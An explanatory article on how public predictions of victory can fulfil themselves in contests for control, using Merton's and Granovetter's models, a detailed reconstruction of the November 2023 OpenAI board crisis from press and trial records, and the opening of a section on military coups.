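# Self-fulfilling predictions of victory in contests for control of AI organizations

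## How a prediction of victory can bring the victory about

A contest for control is a dispute over who has the power to direct an organization or to appoint and remove its leaders. Such contests can arise between boards and chief executives, shareholders and boards, or army officers and governments. Much of the outcome usually depends on people who did not start the dispute, such as employees, investors, suppliers, or ordinary soldiers. These people often want most to be on the winning side. A public prediction about who will win therefore gives them a reason to support the predicted winner, and their support can make the prediction true.

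A board can have all the legal powers it needs and still lose a contest for control within days. In November 2023 the nonprofit board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody had voted those directors out.

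### Formal and practical control

Formal control is the legal right to decide, such as a board's right to dismiss a chief executive. Practical control is the ability to get decisions carried out, which depends on money, computing power and the cooperation of staff and partners. Whoever has formal control usually has practical control too, because employees carry out the board's decisions without first asking who else will. A board with formal control loses practical control when enough people can refuse and have some reason to think others will refuse too.

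At a company that trains large AI models, researchers and engineers obviously matter, because they are scarce and rivals are eager to hire them. Investors matter because development costs far more than most such companies earn in their early years. Suppliers of computing power matter too, and some of them are also large investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's future profits "superstakeholders". It argues that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic built their boards to withstand shareholders but left them exposed to superstakeholders. According to the chapter, Altman returned to OpenAI because of Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and because OpenAI could not replace its workforce.

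*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the filing for Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion in hand. It can cover the difference only if revenue and capital keep coming in, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) pointed out that its customers can leave at any time.

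Legal scholars disagree about what this means for directors whose job is to put a mission ahead of profit. The standard criticism is that they will give way to investors, partners, founders and staff who own shares. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes one version, which calls such directors' influence "largely symbolic". Fried and Reiter themselves worry more about directors who do use their powers and bring about the opposite of what they wanted, and they count the OpenAI dismissal as an example. On either view, the legal right to decide did not determine who won. Weiss (2026) adds that unusual company structures may deter capital and talent, which would leave a safety-minded board with weaker practical control from the start.

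### Merton's bank and the problem of guessing what others will do

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the mechanism its usual name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumor spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank really is insolvent. Merton contrasted the rumor, which helped make the bank insolvent, with a forecast of the return of Halley's comet, which has no effect on the comet's orbit.

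In Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy starts as a false belief about a situation. The belief prompts new behavior, and the behavior makes the belief true. Afterwards, he warned, "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along. (Later writers rediscovered the idea under other names; *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among them.)

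In a contest for control, it is awkward to require that a self-fulfilling prediction be false when it is made, because there may be no fact that makes a forecast false while the outcome is still open. It is more useful here to define the term more broadly, as a forecast that comes true because people believed it and acted on it. Whether the forecaster had good grounds at the time is then a separate question, which evidence can sometimes answer.

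Merton noted two limits. First, a prophecy can destroy itself by changing behavior so that the predicted event does not happen. He called this a "suicidal prophecy" and left it aside. Second, he held that self-fulfilling prophecies work only where no institution prevents them. He cited American bank suspensions, which averaged 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929 and 28 a year in the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits. Human nature had not changed, but depositors no longer had grounds for panic. Other banking laws were introduced in the same period, so insurance does not account for the whole drop.

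Depositors in the parable are playing a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he or she expects the others to choose. It is sensible to leave money in the bank if everyone else does, and to join the queue if everyone else is in it. Employees deciding whether to threaten resignation are in a similar position. An engineer who threatens to quit alone risks her job, but she risks very little if seven hundred employees make the threat together, because the company cannot function without them.

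People's beliefs about each other matter as much as their own preferences. Most of a company's researchers might be willing to leave if the rest did, and each might guess this, yet they might all stay because none can tell whether her colleagues have guessed the same about her. They lack common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. An open letter with a growing list of names creates common knowledge because all its readers can see that the others see the same list. A signature on such a letter is a bandwagon signal, a visible act that shows others how many have joined a side. A public post or an early vote count can serve the same purpose.

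Bandwagon signals may be honest, but manufactured inevitability is a deliberate effort to make one side's victory look certain before it is, so that others act as if it were. In practice the two overlap, because campaigners who publish a true count usually do so when it looks best.

### Granovetter's model with a hundred employees

A simple model by another sociologist, Mark Granovetter, shows most clearly how much difference one claim can make. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a crowd on the edge of a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, votes and migration as well, and it fits a staff revolt unchanged.

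Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must have joined before they will. It reflects all the costs and benefits the person sees in joining. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones, because they have more to lose if the strike stays small. By the same reasoning, a good alternative, such as a firm job offer elsewhere, should lower an employee's threshold for walking out.

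In a hypothetical company with 100 employees, a letter threatening mass resignation is circulating, and each employee has a threshold, the number of others who must sign before they will. One employee has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The employee with threshold 0 signs first, which is enough for the employee with threshold 1 to sign. Those two signatures are enough for the employee with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have signed.

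If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the employee whose threshold is 1, the average threshold in the company rises from 49.50 to 49.51. The first employee signs as before, but nobody is willing to be second, and the revolt stops at one person. A reporter would probably describe the first company as mutinous and the second as loyal with one malcontent, although 99 of the 100 employees are the same in both. Granovetter's main lesson was that one cannot safely infer people's wishes from the outcome.

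A false report can restart the stalled revolt. Suppose word goes round that two people have signed, when only one has. The two employees with threshold 2 believe it and sign. The true count is now three, which is enough for the employee with threshold 3, and from there the letter fills up as it did before. By the end of the day, more people have signed than the report claimed. The report did not have to reach everyone. If only one of the employees with threshold 2 had heard it, her signature would have brought the true count to two, and the other would have signed because of the true count.

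A true report can have a similar effect. Granovetter discussed cases in which people act but keep it quiet, so others do nothing even though the real number already exceeds their thresholds. Merton called this "pluralistic ignorance". If three people had signed in secret, publishing the true count would set off the same chain.

Personal ties also affect whether people join. Granovetter gave the example of a man who will join once half of a crowd of 100 has joined. So far only 48 have. But he knows 20 of the people present, 15 of those have joined, and he gives friends twice the weight of strangers. He therefore counts the share as 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. Similarly, a message that staff pass from colleague to colleague may persuade people who would not be swayed by the same number in a newspaper.

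Granovetter showed that the outcome is fragile even when thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with that spread, about 37 percent of them will contain nobody willing to go first. About another 14 percent will have one person willing to go first and nobody willing to go second. In just over half of the crowds, then, at most one person acts, only because of who happened to turn up.

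### When a claim holds and when it collapses

The model gives a general test. Write F(p) for the share of employees whose threshold is p or lower, in other words the share who will join once they believe that a share p has joined. If r(t) is the share who have joined at step t, Granovetter's rule is

r(t+1) = F[r(t)]

and the process comes to rest where F(r) = r. His employees respond to a count they can see. A prediction of victory puts an expected count in its place, but the arithmetic is the same as long as people act on the expectation.

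Suppose everyone believes a claim that a share p has joined or is about to, and let F(p) be the share who act on it. The claim sustains itself only if F(p) is at least p. In that case, the actual share equals or exceeds p, and nobody who acted has reason to regret it. If F(p) is less than p, the actual share falls short and can't catch up later, because a smaller share never leads more people to join than a larger one.

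A second company shows how an inflated claim can fail. Its 100 employees have thresholds that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 10. Without such a claim, the revolt settles at about one person. The table shows what happens after three inflated claims, assuming that people who joined because of the claim drop out if the true count turns out to be below their threshold.

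| Claimed number of joiners | Join on believing the claim | Remain or join at the next count | At the count after that | Settles at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 | 16 | 18 | 24 | 100 |
| 20 | 31 | 72 | 100 | 100 |

The claim of ten fails. Seven people act on it, but the four most cautious of them see that too few others have joined and withdraw, and the rest follow until the original malcontent is alone again. The claim of 15 succeeds, even though it is further from the truth, because the tipping point in this company lies between 14 and 15. This is one reason people who try to make their victory seem inevitable tend to announce that the matter is settled rather than that they are gaining ground. The risk is that a bolder claim is harder to believe.

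These results can change depending on whether people can back out and how many employees would stay whatever their colleagues did. Granovetter's simple model doesn't let people back out, and if nobody can withdraw a signature, the failed claim of ten would still leave about seven people committed. If 60 of the 100 employees would stay regardless, F(p) could never exceed 40 percent, and any claim above that would fail at the first honest count.

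In companies like the second one, a revolt of one person and a revolt of a hundred are both stable. The economist Thomas Schelling reached a similar result at about the same time as Granovetter. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling's main finding was that the same set of preferences may have several stable outcomes, and the applications of his model include bank runs, voting and revolutions. Predictions have the most power in such cases because they can determine which outcome occurs. Granovetter also found that small changes in the spread of thresholds can leave only one stable outcome. With the average threshold held at 25, a revolt that starts from nothing stalls at about six people or fewer until the standard deviation reaches roughly 12.2. Just past that point, it spreads to nearly everyone, even without a false claim.

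The model leaves out people who join and then drop out as the crowd grows. Granovetter mentions a cautious rioter who joins when half the crowd has joined but, fearing reprisals, goes home when 90 percent has. An employee might likewise sign a letter to put pressure on a board, then back out once nearly all the staff seem likely to leave. If enough employees did this, a claim of overwhelming support could reduce support, as in Merton's suicidal prophecy.

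### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Merton's rumor was false when it started. In 1954 Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, asked whether an honest forecaster who knows that publishing an election forecast will shift some votes can still publish an accurate one. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that public forecasts of the economy defeat themselves by changing the behavior they predict. Simon proved that an accurate public forecast is possible in principle, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved the same for prices, also in 1954.

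Suppose a candidate would receive 55 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that a published forecast adds a fifth of a point to her vote for each point it is above 50. If a pollster publishes 55, the candidate will get 56, so the forecast will be a point too low. A forecast of 56.25 would be exactly right, because publishing it would add 1.25 points to her vote.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the general argument in a form that can be drawn. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting vote up the side, both from 0 to 100 percent, so forecast and result agree on the diagonal. A line from the left edge to the right edge shows what vote each forecast would produce. If the line has no breaks and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication.

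The proof requires an unbroken line, but voters and employees come in whole numbers, so the true line moves in steps. The conclusion still holds for bandwagon effects. If a higher forecast never lowers support, the line can only jump upward. A line that starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it cannot get across by jumping upward, so it must land on the diagonal at some point. This is not guaranteed for underdog effects, in which people turn toward the side expected to lose, because the line can then jump downward past the diagonal.

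Simon's forecaster needs the result to equal the forecast. A partisan in a contest for control needs the result only to reach or exceed it, so a prediction that 60 percent will defect still succeeds if 95 percent do. A claim that a share p will defect therefore passes the test if F(p), the share who defect once the claim is made, is at least p.

If a forecast can be accurate and influential at once, an observer can learn little about its influence from its accuracy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that a forecaster can predict well either by learning how things stand or by steering them toward the prediction. A commentator who calls every boardroom fight correctly may be well informed, or his readers may act on what he writes. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can efficiently find self-consistent predictions from data, but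 that these predictions may still be poor. In the paper's extreme case, the predictions match the observed frequencies perfectly but explain none of the variation in outcomes, and the data look as though the forecaster had no effect on them.

### Three questions to put to every case

Whether a claim was unfounded depends on what the speaker knew when making it, not on how things turned out. A statement that most of the staff will leave is a guess on the first evening of a dispute, but close to a report once most of the staff have signed a letter. It therefore matters when the claim was made and when support was counted. Insiders' claims are harder to judge, because someone who has spent the day on the telephone with investors may sound like a propagandist while describing commitments he already has.

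To judge whether a prediction of victory helped bring the victory about, one needs to know who heard it, whether they believed it, and whether they were still undecided. In the company with the stalled letter, the false report worked because it reached someone whose threshold was 2. The same report, however prominent, would have achieved nothing if it had reached only employees with thresholds above 50.

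Employees who act together might have done so without any prediction of victory. Granovetter borrows Max Weber's example of people in a street who put up their umbrellas at the same time because of the rain, not because of one another. Employees who all resign after a dismissal may likewise be responding to the dismissal itself, or to a threat to the value of their shares. A rival's job offer is harder to classify because it can both lower thresholds, which would matter even if nobody predicted anything, and make a mass departure look more likely. Granovetter thought a threshold model had little to offer where most people's thresholds are 0 or 100 percent, since their behavior then does not depend on anyone else's.

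Measuring thresholds directly is difficult. Granovetter describes a test in which David Dozier used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how a woman's circumstances related to her threshold, then predicted the course of adoption in the other five. The model did far better than ordinary statistical methods when circumstances explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Nobody has data of that kind for a boardroom fight, so answering the third question requires cruder evidence, such as how many people had committed themselves before they heard the claim, and whether similar people who never heard it behaved differently.

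## OpenAI, November 2023: five days of claims about who would win

The dispute at OpenAI is better documented than most boardroom fights. Much of it took place on social media and in the press, where posts and articles are dated, often to the hour. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had fallen out with the company, sued it in 2024, and the lawsuit revealed private messages and sworn testimony from most of the people involved.

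### A nonprofit board above a capped-profit company

In 2023 a nonprofit founded in 2015 controlled the business that built and sold ChatGPT. Since 2019 that business had been a "capped-profit" company, whose investors could earn returns only up to a set limit. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission, which was to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. In a 2018 term sheet, OpenAI had warned prospective investors that the directors' fiduciary duties (their legal duties of loyalty and care) would "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit", and that investors would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* summarizes the term sheet, which was a court exhibit. Microsoft became the largest investor on such terms, committing $13 billion.

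The board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, its chair and OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Four votes were enough to remove a chief executive. In a deposition in Musk's lawsuit on October 1, 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said it had not seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". News reports at the time said that none of the four directors who voted for the dismissal held equity. That was probably wrong about Sutskever, who testified that he had a stake by the time he left OpenAI in 2024.

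### Thursday and Friday: the dismissal

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document ending Altman's employment and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Hayden Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reconstructed this and much of what followed from the trial record in May 2026.

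Sutskever had set out the case against Altman in a 52-page memo, which began by accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever testified that he fully believed her and that it had not occurred to him to check her accounts with the colleagues involved. He sent the memo to the outside directors as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

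OpenAI announced the decision in a blog post on Friday afternoon. The board gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and no example. The announcement correctly reported that Altman was out and Murati was in charge, but whether the board's reason was true is still disputed. Nobody outside a very small group could have judged it that Friday, because the memo stayed private and employees did not know that Murati, their new interim chief executive, had supplied much of the evidence.

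The first outside signals of support favored the board. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the journalist Kara Swisher (2023) that he got a call about the change on Friday and that Microsoft put out a statement right afterwards. That statement, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023), said Microsoft would "remain committed to our partnership, and to Mira and the team". In a memo quoted by NDTV, Murati told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had "expressed their unwavering support". Given Nadella's public statement, this was probably a fair report of what he had told her, but it was out of date by Sunday at the latest, when he was leading the negotiations over Altman's return.

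The board had removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company; within hours he posted "I quit". He and Altman said in a joint statement that they were "shocked and saddened". The Verge's *Where we are with the Sam Altman thing* (2023) listed three senior researchers who had reportedly resigned in protest, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor. All four acted before anyone published a forecast that Altman would return.

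Sutskever did not anticipate the employees' reaction. According to a later newspaper article, he had expected them to cheer, but he testified that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

### Saturday: an agreement in principle and a deadline

On Saturday morning, November 18, *The New York Times* reported, citing three anonymous sources, that Altman and Brockman were pitching a new AI company to investors. The same day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent employees a memo that soon reached the press. Oreskovic's (2023) running timeline, *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*, quotes his assurance that the dismissal had nothing to do with "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". Lightcap attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in communication. The board had indeed not accused Altman of financial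 crime or a security failure, but the assurance was incomplete, because the directors' complaints about his candor included what he had told them about OpenAI's safety processes, as Field's later account makes clear. Still, for employees deciding whom to back, the memo removed the most serious reasons to side with the board, and it came from a member of management.

The first public report that the decision might not stand came that afternoon. According to The Verge's *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO* (2023), "multiple people familiar with the matter" said that the board was talking to Altman about coming back. One of them called him "ambivalent" and said he would want significant changes in governance. Kaur (2023), in *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO*, soon relayed the report for the news agency Reuters in a single sentence, citing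 only The Verge.

The Verge then reported a much stronger claim from "a source close to Altman". The source said the board had agreed in principle to resign and to let Altman and Brockman return, but had since "waffled" and missed a 5 p.m. Pacific time deadline by which many employees were set to resign. The reporters themselves predicted that if Altman started a new company, those employees "would assuredly go with him".

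Talks were certainly under way on Saturday, and a second report gives some support to the claim of an agreement in principle. Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023), in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse*, reported for Bloomberg on Sunday that the directors had agreed in principle to step down and were vetting possible successors, but had so far refused to make it official. Their sources were also anonymous and may have overlapped with The Verge's. Altman's text to Murati on Sunday evening, asking why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", is perhaps better evidence. He was writing privately to an ally and had no audience to impress, so he probably believed that the directors had said something of the kind. But he had not yet won, because the directors could still abandon the agreement, and they later did.

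The directors were also considering a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal, under which Anthropic's executives would take over the leadership, on a call on Saturday or possibly Sunday. He did not know which side had approached the other. On a second call, Anthropic's leaders, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, expressed excitement but also raised practical difficulties. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. As he remembered it, the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost immediately because of obstacles that Anthropic had raised, which Sutskever could not identify. The public did not know about the talks. If his memory is right, people who read on Saturday night that the board was about to give way did not know that its members were looking for an alternative.

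The deadline was less firm than it appeared. On Saturday it sounded like the moment when employees would walk out. A day later The Verge, in *It’s the endgame for Sam Altman’s potential return to OpenAI* (2023), cited a source close to Altman who said that Altman had set it himself. When 5 p.m. passed, Patel and Lawler, who were running The Verge's live coverage, told readers that "mass resignations at OpenAI may come soon". Oreskovic noted that it was unclear whether anyone had resigned. There had evidently been no mass resignations, since two days later hundreds of employees were still only threatening to resign.

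*Forbes* reported on Saturday, again citing anonymous sources, that some investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening to sue and to withdraw computing power. Oreskovic could not tell whether the plan was connected to the talks between Altman and the board.

On Saturday night Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in a memo that the company was "optimistic" that Altman and Brockman would return, and promised more news on Sunday morning. *The Information*, a technology news site, obtained the memo, so the forecast also reached the public. Unlike the earlier forecasts, it went straight to the people whose cooperation both sides needed, and it came from an executive with access to the talks. But by Sunday Bloomberg was listing Kwon, with Murati and Lightcap, among the leaders pressing the board to resign, so "the company" in his memo meant its management, not the directors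 who formally controlled it.

The same night, Altman posted "I love the OpenAI team so much" on X (formerly Twitter). Murati and many employees answered with blue hearts. According to Field, hundreds took part in the online campaign. Many employees also posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

A heart can mean affection, loyalty or a threat to resign, and the employees who posted one did not say which they meant. On Sunday, the source close to Altman said the hearts were "meant to demonstrate how many people would leave for a new company with him". If so, they were bandwagon signals, but posting one did not commit an employee to leaving. The number of hearts was therefore an accurate measure of support for Altman but a much less reliable count of people who would leave.

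### Sunday: the forecasts fail

At 7:31 on Sunday morning, November 19, Scott emailed Nadella and several other Microsoft colleagues "our best understanding of what was going on". He described a growing rift between Sutskever and Altman over several matters. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the email's opening lines from the court record.

By midday Sunday, Altman and Brockman were negotiating at OpenAI's headquarters. Chang and colleagues published their account at 1:24 p.m. Pacific and described an impasse over who would sit on the board, with Nadella "leading the charge" between the factions. They also reported one of the firmest predictions of the weekend: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, "will be on the new board, several people said". The prediction was premature, since the existing board had not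 resigned and, according to the same article, was refusing to. It proved correct by Wednesday, when Taylor became chair.

Altman had set a second deadline, again for 5 p.m. It passed like the first.

The main record of what happened next inside the building is 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman told her that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept "a configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work and that they needed to prepare a "plan b". Altman was not talking to the board, but Murati was, and he asked her, "can you indicate directionally good or bad? satya and others anxious." She replied, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad."

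Altman wanted to join the discussion, but Murati told him that the directors did not want him there. He offered to "just walk away if that helps". She said the directors had taken her through all their reasons why he could not be chief executive and wanted someone other than her in the job that night, a man she described as "rando twitch guy". She said she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

Field puts Murati's "very bad" message at around 2:30 on Monday morning. That seems too late, because she was describing an appointment still to come, and The Verge reported that appointment at 9:21 p.m. Pacific on Sunday. The timestamp is probably in universal time, in which case she sent the message at about 6:30 p.m. in San Francisco. Altman's side would then have known that its forecasts had failed nearly three hours before the public did.

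The messages also show how much the two sides disagreed about who had authority. Murati, using her powers as interim chief executive, had rehired Altman, and she confirmed to him that D'Angelo knew. At some point Altman asked whether it was time to send the board "the letter from the employees". Murati thought it "wouldn't matter". She said the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want Altman's "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI was trying to build). She turned out to be wrong about this, or at least the directors changed their minds within two days.

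The board said in a statement that Sunday that it "firmly stands by its decision" and that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this". Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

Shear's appointment contradicted nearly everything that well-placed people had predicted since Saturday afternoon. The directors had neither resigned nor reinstated Altman, and Kwon's optimism had lasted about a day. The board still held formal control and had just used it to appoint Shear against the wishes of the company's interim chief executive, its largest investor and most of its senior managers.

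Nadella responded for Microsoft late on Sunday night, in a statement that Microsoft (2023) dates to November 19. He said he looked forward to working with Shear and "OAI's new leadership team". He also announced that Altman, whom OpenAI's board had dismissed, "will be joining Microsoft" along with Brockman and some of their colleagues, and that Altman and Brockman would run a new team for advanced AI research.

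### Monday: the staff letter

Many people took Nadella's announcement to mean that Altman and Brockman had already joined Microsoft. At 8:33 a.m. Pacific on Monday, November 20, Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, told *Fortune*'s readers that the two men "now work for Microsoft". The introduction to Nadella's interview with Swisher more cautiously referred to Altman's "presumed arrival". That caution was justified, because Nadella had announced an intention, and both men ended up back at OpenAI. Still, the announcement was a much more reliable sign of what Microsoft was willing to do than Saturday's leaks, because a named chief executive had made it in public and could be held to it.

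By then employees were signing a letter to the board, which Swisher posted online. They accused the directors of having "jeopardized all of this work", of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI, and of replacing Murati "against the best interests of the company". Their threat to leave was not quite consistent. They wrote first that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone, and then that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. They wanted Altman and Brockman to be reinstated and all the current directors to resign after appointing two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Hurd, a politician, had been on OpenAI's board before.

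This text refers to Microsoft's offer, so it cannot be exactly what Altman had in mind if he asked Murati about the letter early on Sunday evening. There may have been an earlier draft. It is not known how many employees had committed themselves before they heard about the offer, which made leaving easier.

The reported number of signers rose quickly. On Monday, Fortune (2023) counted more than 500 out of 700 employees, and InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* gave a similar figure. Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, later put the number of signers on Monday at 700. The size of the workforce was also uncertain, and *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* put it at around 770. The shares below use this larger workforce figure.

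| Signatures reported | Date of the count | Share of about 770 employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | Monday, November 20 | At least 65% | Fortune |
| 700 | Monday, November 20, in an article published on November 22 | 91% | Gordon |
| More than 750 | "Within days" of the dismissal, in an article from May 2026 | At least 97% | Field |

Each of these counts seems to have been at least roughly correct when reporters published it. They differ as evidence from the hearts because each signer put their name to a specific threat and specific demands. But the signers had only threatened to resign, and staff had other things to weigh, including a pending sale of their shares. Nobody found out how many of the 750 would have gone to Microsoft.

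Murati's name came first on the list, and Sutskever's was the most surprising. He was one of the four directors who had signed Altman's dismissal on Thursday, but on Monday he publicly regretted his part in it and signed a letter demanding that the board, himself included, resign. At the trial he explained that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

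Sutskever said in his deposition that OpenAI's executives met with the directors after the dismissal and told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission, and said she put it even more directly than that. The signers of the letter quoted the remark back to the board. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

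Murati immediately used his signature in a new forecast, texting Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". Field dates the text to early Monday.

"For real this time?" Scott asked.

"It seems so," she replied, because Sutskever had "signed our petition". Scott's question suggests he had heard such forecasts before and learned to discount them. This one was also too early, by more than a day. But it was based on something that had happened, the loss of one of the board's four members, while Saturday's forecasts were based on private agreements that directors were said to have made.

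Later that morning Murati asked Nadella for another public statement, one that "shows support for the joint team". The employees were threatening to leave together for Microsoft, but Murati, one of the organizers, was afraid of losing some researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind or Musk's company xAI.

Before the outcome was known, Nadella promised changes in how OpenAI was run and remarked that "surprises are bad" (Jones 2023, *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*, published at 5:22 p.m. Pacific on Monday).

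### Tuesday and Wednesday: the settlement

On Tuesday, November 21, Bloomberg reported that D'Angelo and Altman were talking again. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s board may be coming around to Sam Altman returning* relayed its report that Altman might return as chief executive within the week and might sit on a transitional board, possibly alongside Taylor. This report was more hedged than the weekend's. It turned out to be nearly right, though it only described several scenarios under discussion and did not claim that the directors had agreed to any.

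The contest ended late on Tuesday night in San Francisco (early Wednesday, November 22, on the East Coast), when OpenAI announced on X that it had "reached an agreement in principle for Sam Altman to return to OpenAI as CEO". The source close to Altman had used almost the same words on Saturday, but this statement came from the company and named the directors, who were Taylor as chair, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo.

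The terms fell somewhat short of what the letter had asked for. The signers had demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo stayed. They had suggested Taylor and Hurd as new directors, but only Taylor was appointed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman got his job back but did not at first regain his board seat. Gordon reported that Shear, after less than three days as interim CEO, said he was "deeply pleased" and that this was the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved", and that Altman thanked Nadella for his support. The new board set up a special committee to look into the dismissal, and the committee's lawyers interviewed Sutskever, among others.

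### Accounts under oath

Witnesses disagree most about Murati's role. In recorded testimony that the court heard on May 6, 2026, she stood by her criticism of Altman, saying he had told different people opposite things and created "chaos". But she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her describing her fear at the time that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart."

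Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, but that after the dismissal Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and "totally uninterested" in telling her team that she had contributed to it. Murati had told the board that she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In Toner's view, Murati failed to see that her own support was what would have legitimized the decision.

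Both women had reasons to tell the story as they did. Toner had lost her seat, and Murati had worked for Altman's return after supplying material for the case against him. The documents support parts of each account. Murati's texts on Sunday show her working hard for Altman, which fits her testimony that she wanted him to stay. But on Friday she accepted the post and told employees about Microsoft's "unwavering support" for the new arrangement, and no document made public so far shows her explaining to them her part in the dismissal. She could have thought both that Altman managed badly and that firing him would be a disaster. Toner's complaint would still stand, since by Saturday night hundreds of employees could see that Murati supported Altman but not why the board had expected her to side with it.

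Altman testified on May 12, 2026, and rejected earlier testimony that had depicted him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." His texts from the Sunday suggest that he thought the directors had changed their minds about taking him back, and that he alternated between offering to leave and preparing an alternative with Microsoft. The jury did not have to decide whether he was honest, because it found on May 18 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

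## Military coups: why plotters seize the broadcaster first

The five-day contest for control of OpenAI happened only once, so nobody can test how it would have ended without the predictions. Military coups are also contests for control, and soldiers have attempted more than 470 of them since 1950, enough to compare the successes with the failures. Plotters have long made it a rule to seize the main radio or television station before almost anything else, though it is not obvious why they need it so badly when they have tanks.

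### Officers who want to avoid the losing side

The political scientist Naunihal Singh proposed an answer in *Seizing Power* (2014). According to the historian Danny Orbach in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), earlier writers mostly treated a coup either as a battle, which the stronger or more skillful side wins, or as a violent election, which goes to the side with more support among officers or the public.

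Singh rejects the comparison with battle because both sides want to rule the country without destroying it. They hold back some of their force, and they usually surrender or flee when they start losing. Edward Luttwak's handbook, *Coup d'État*, is the classic statement of the battle view, but he concedes part of Singh's point in the 2016 edition, writing that coups "fail totally if the situation degenerates into civil war".

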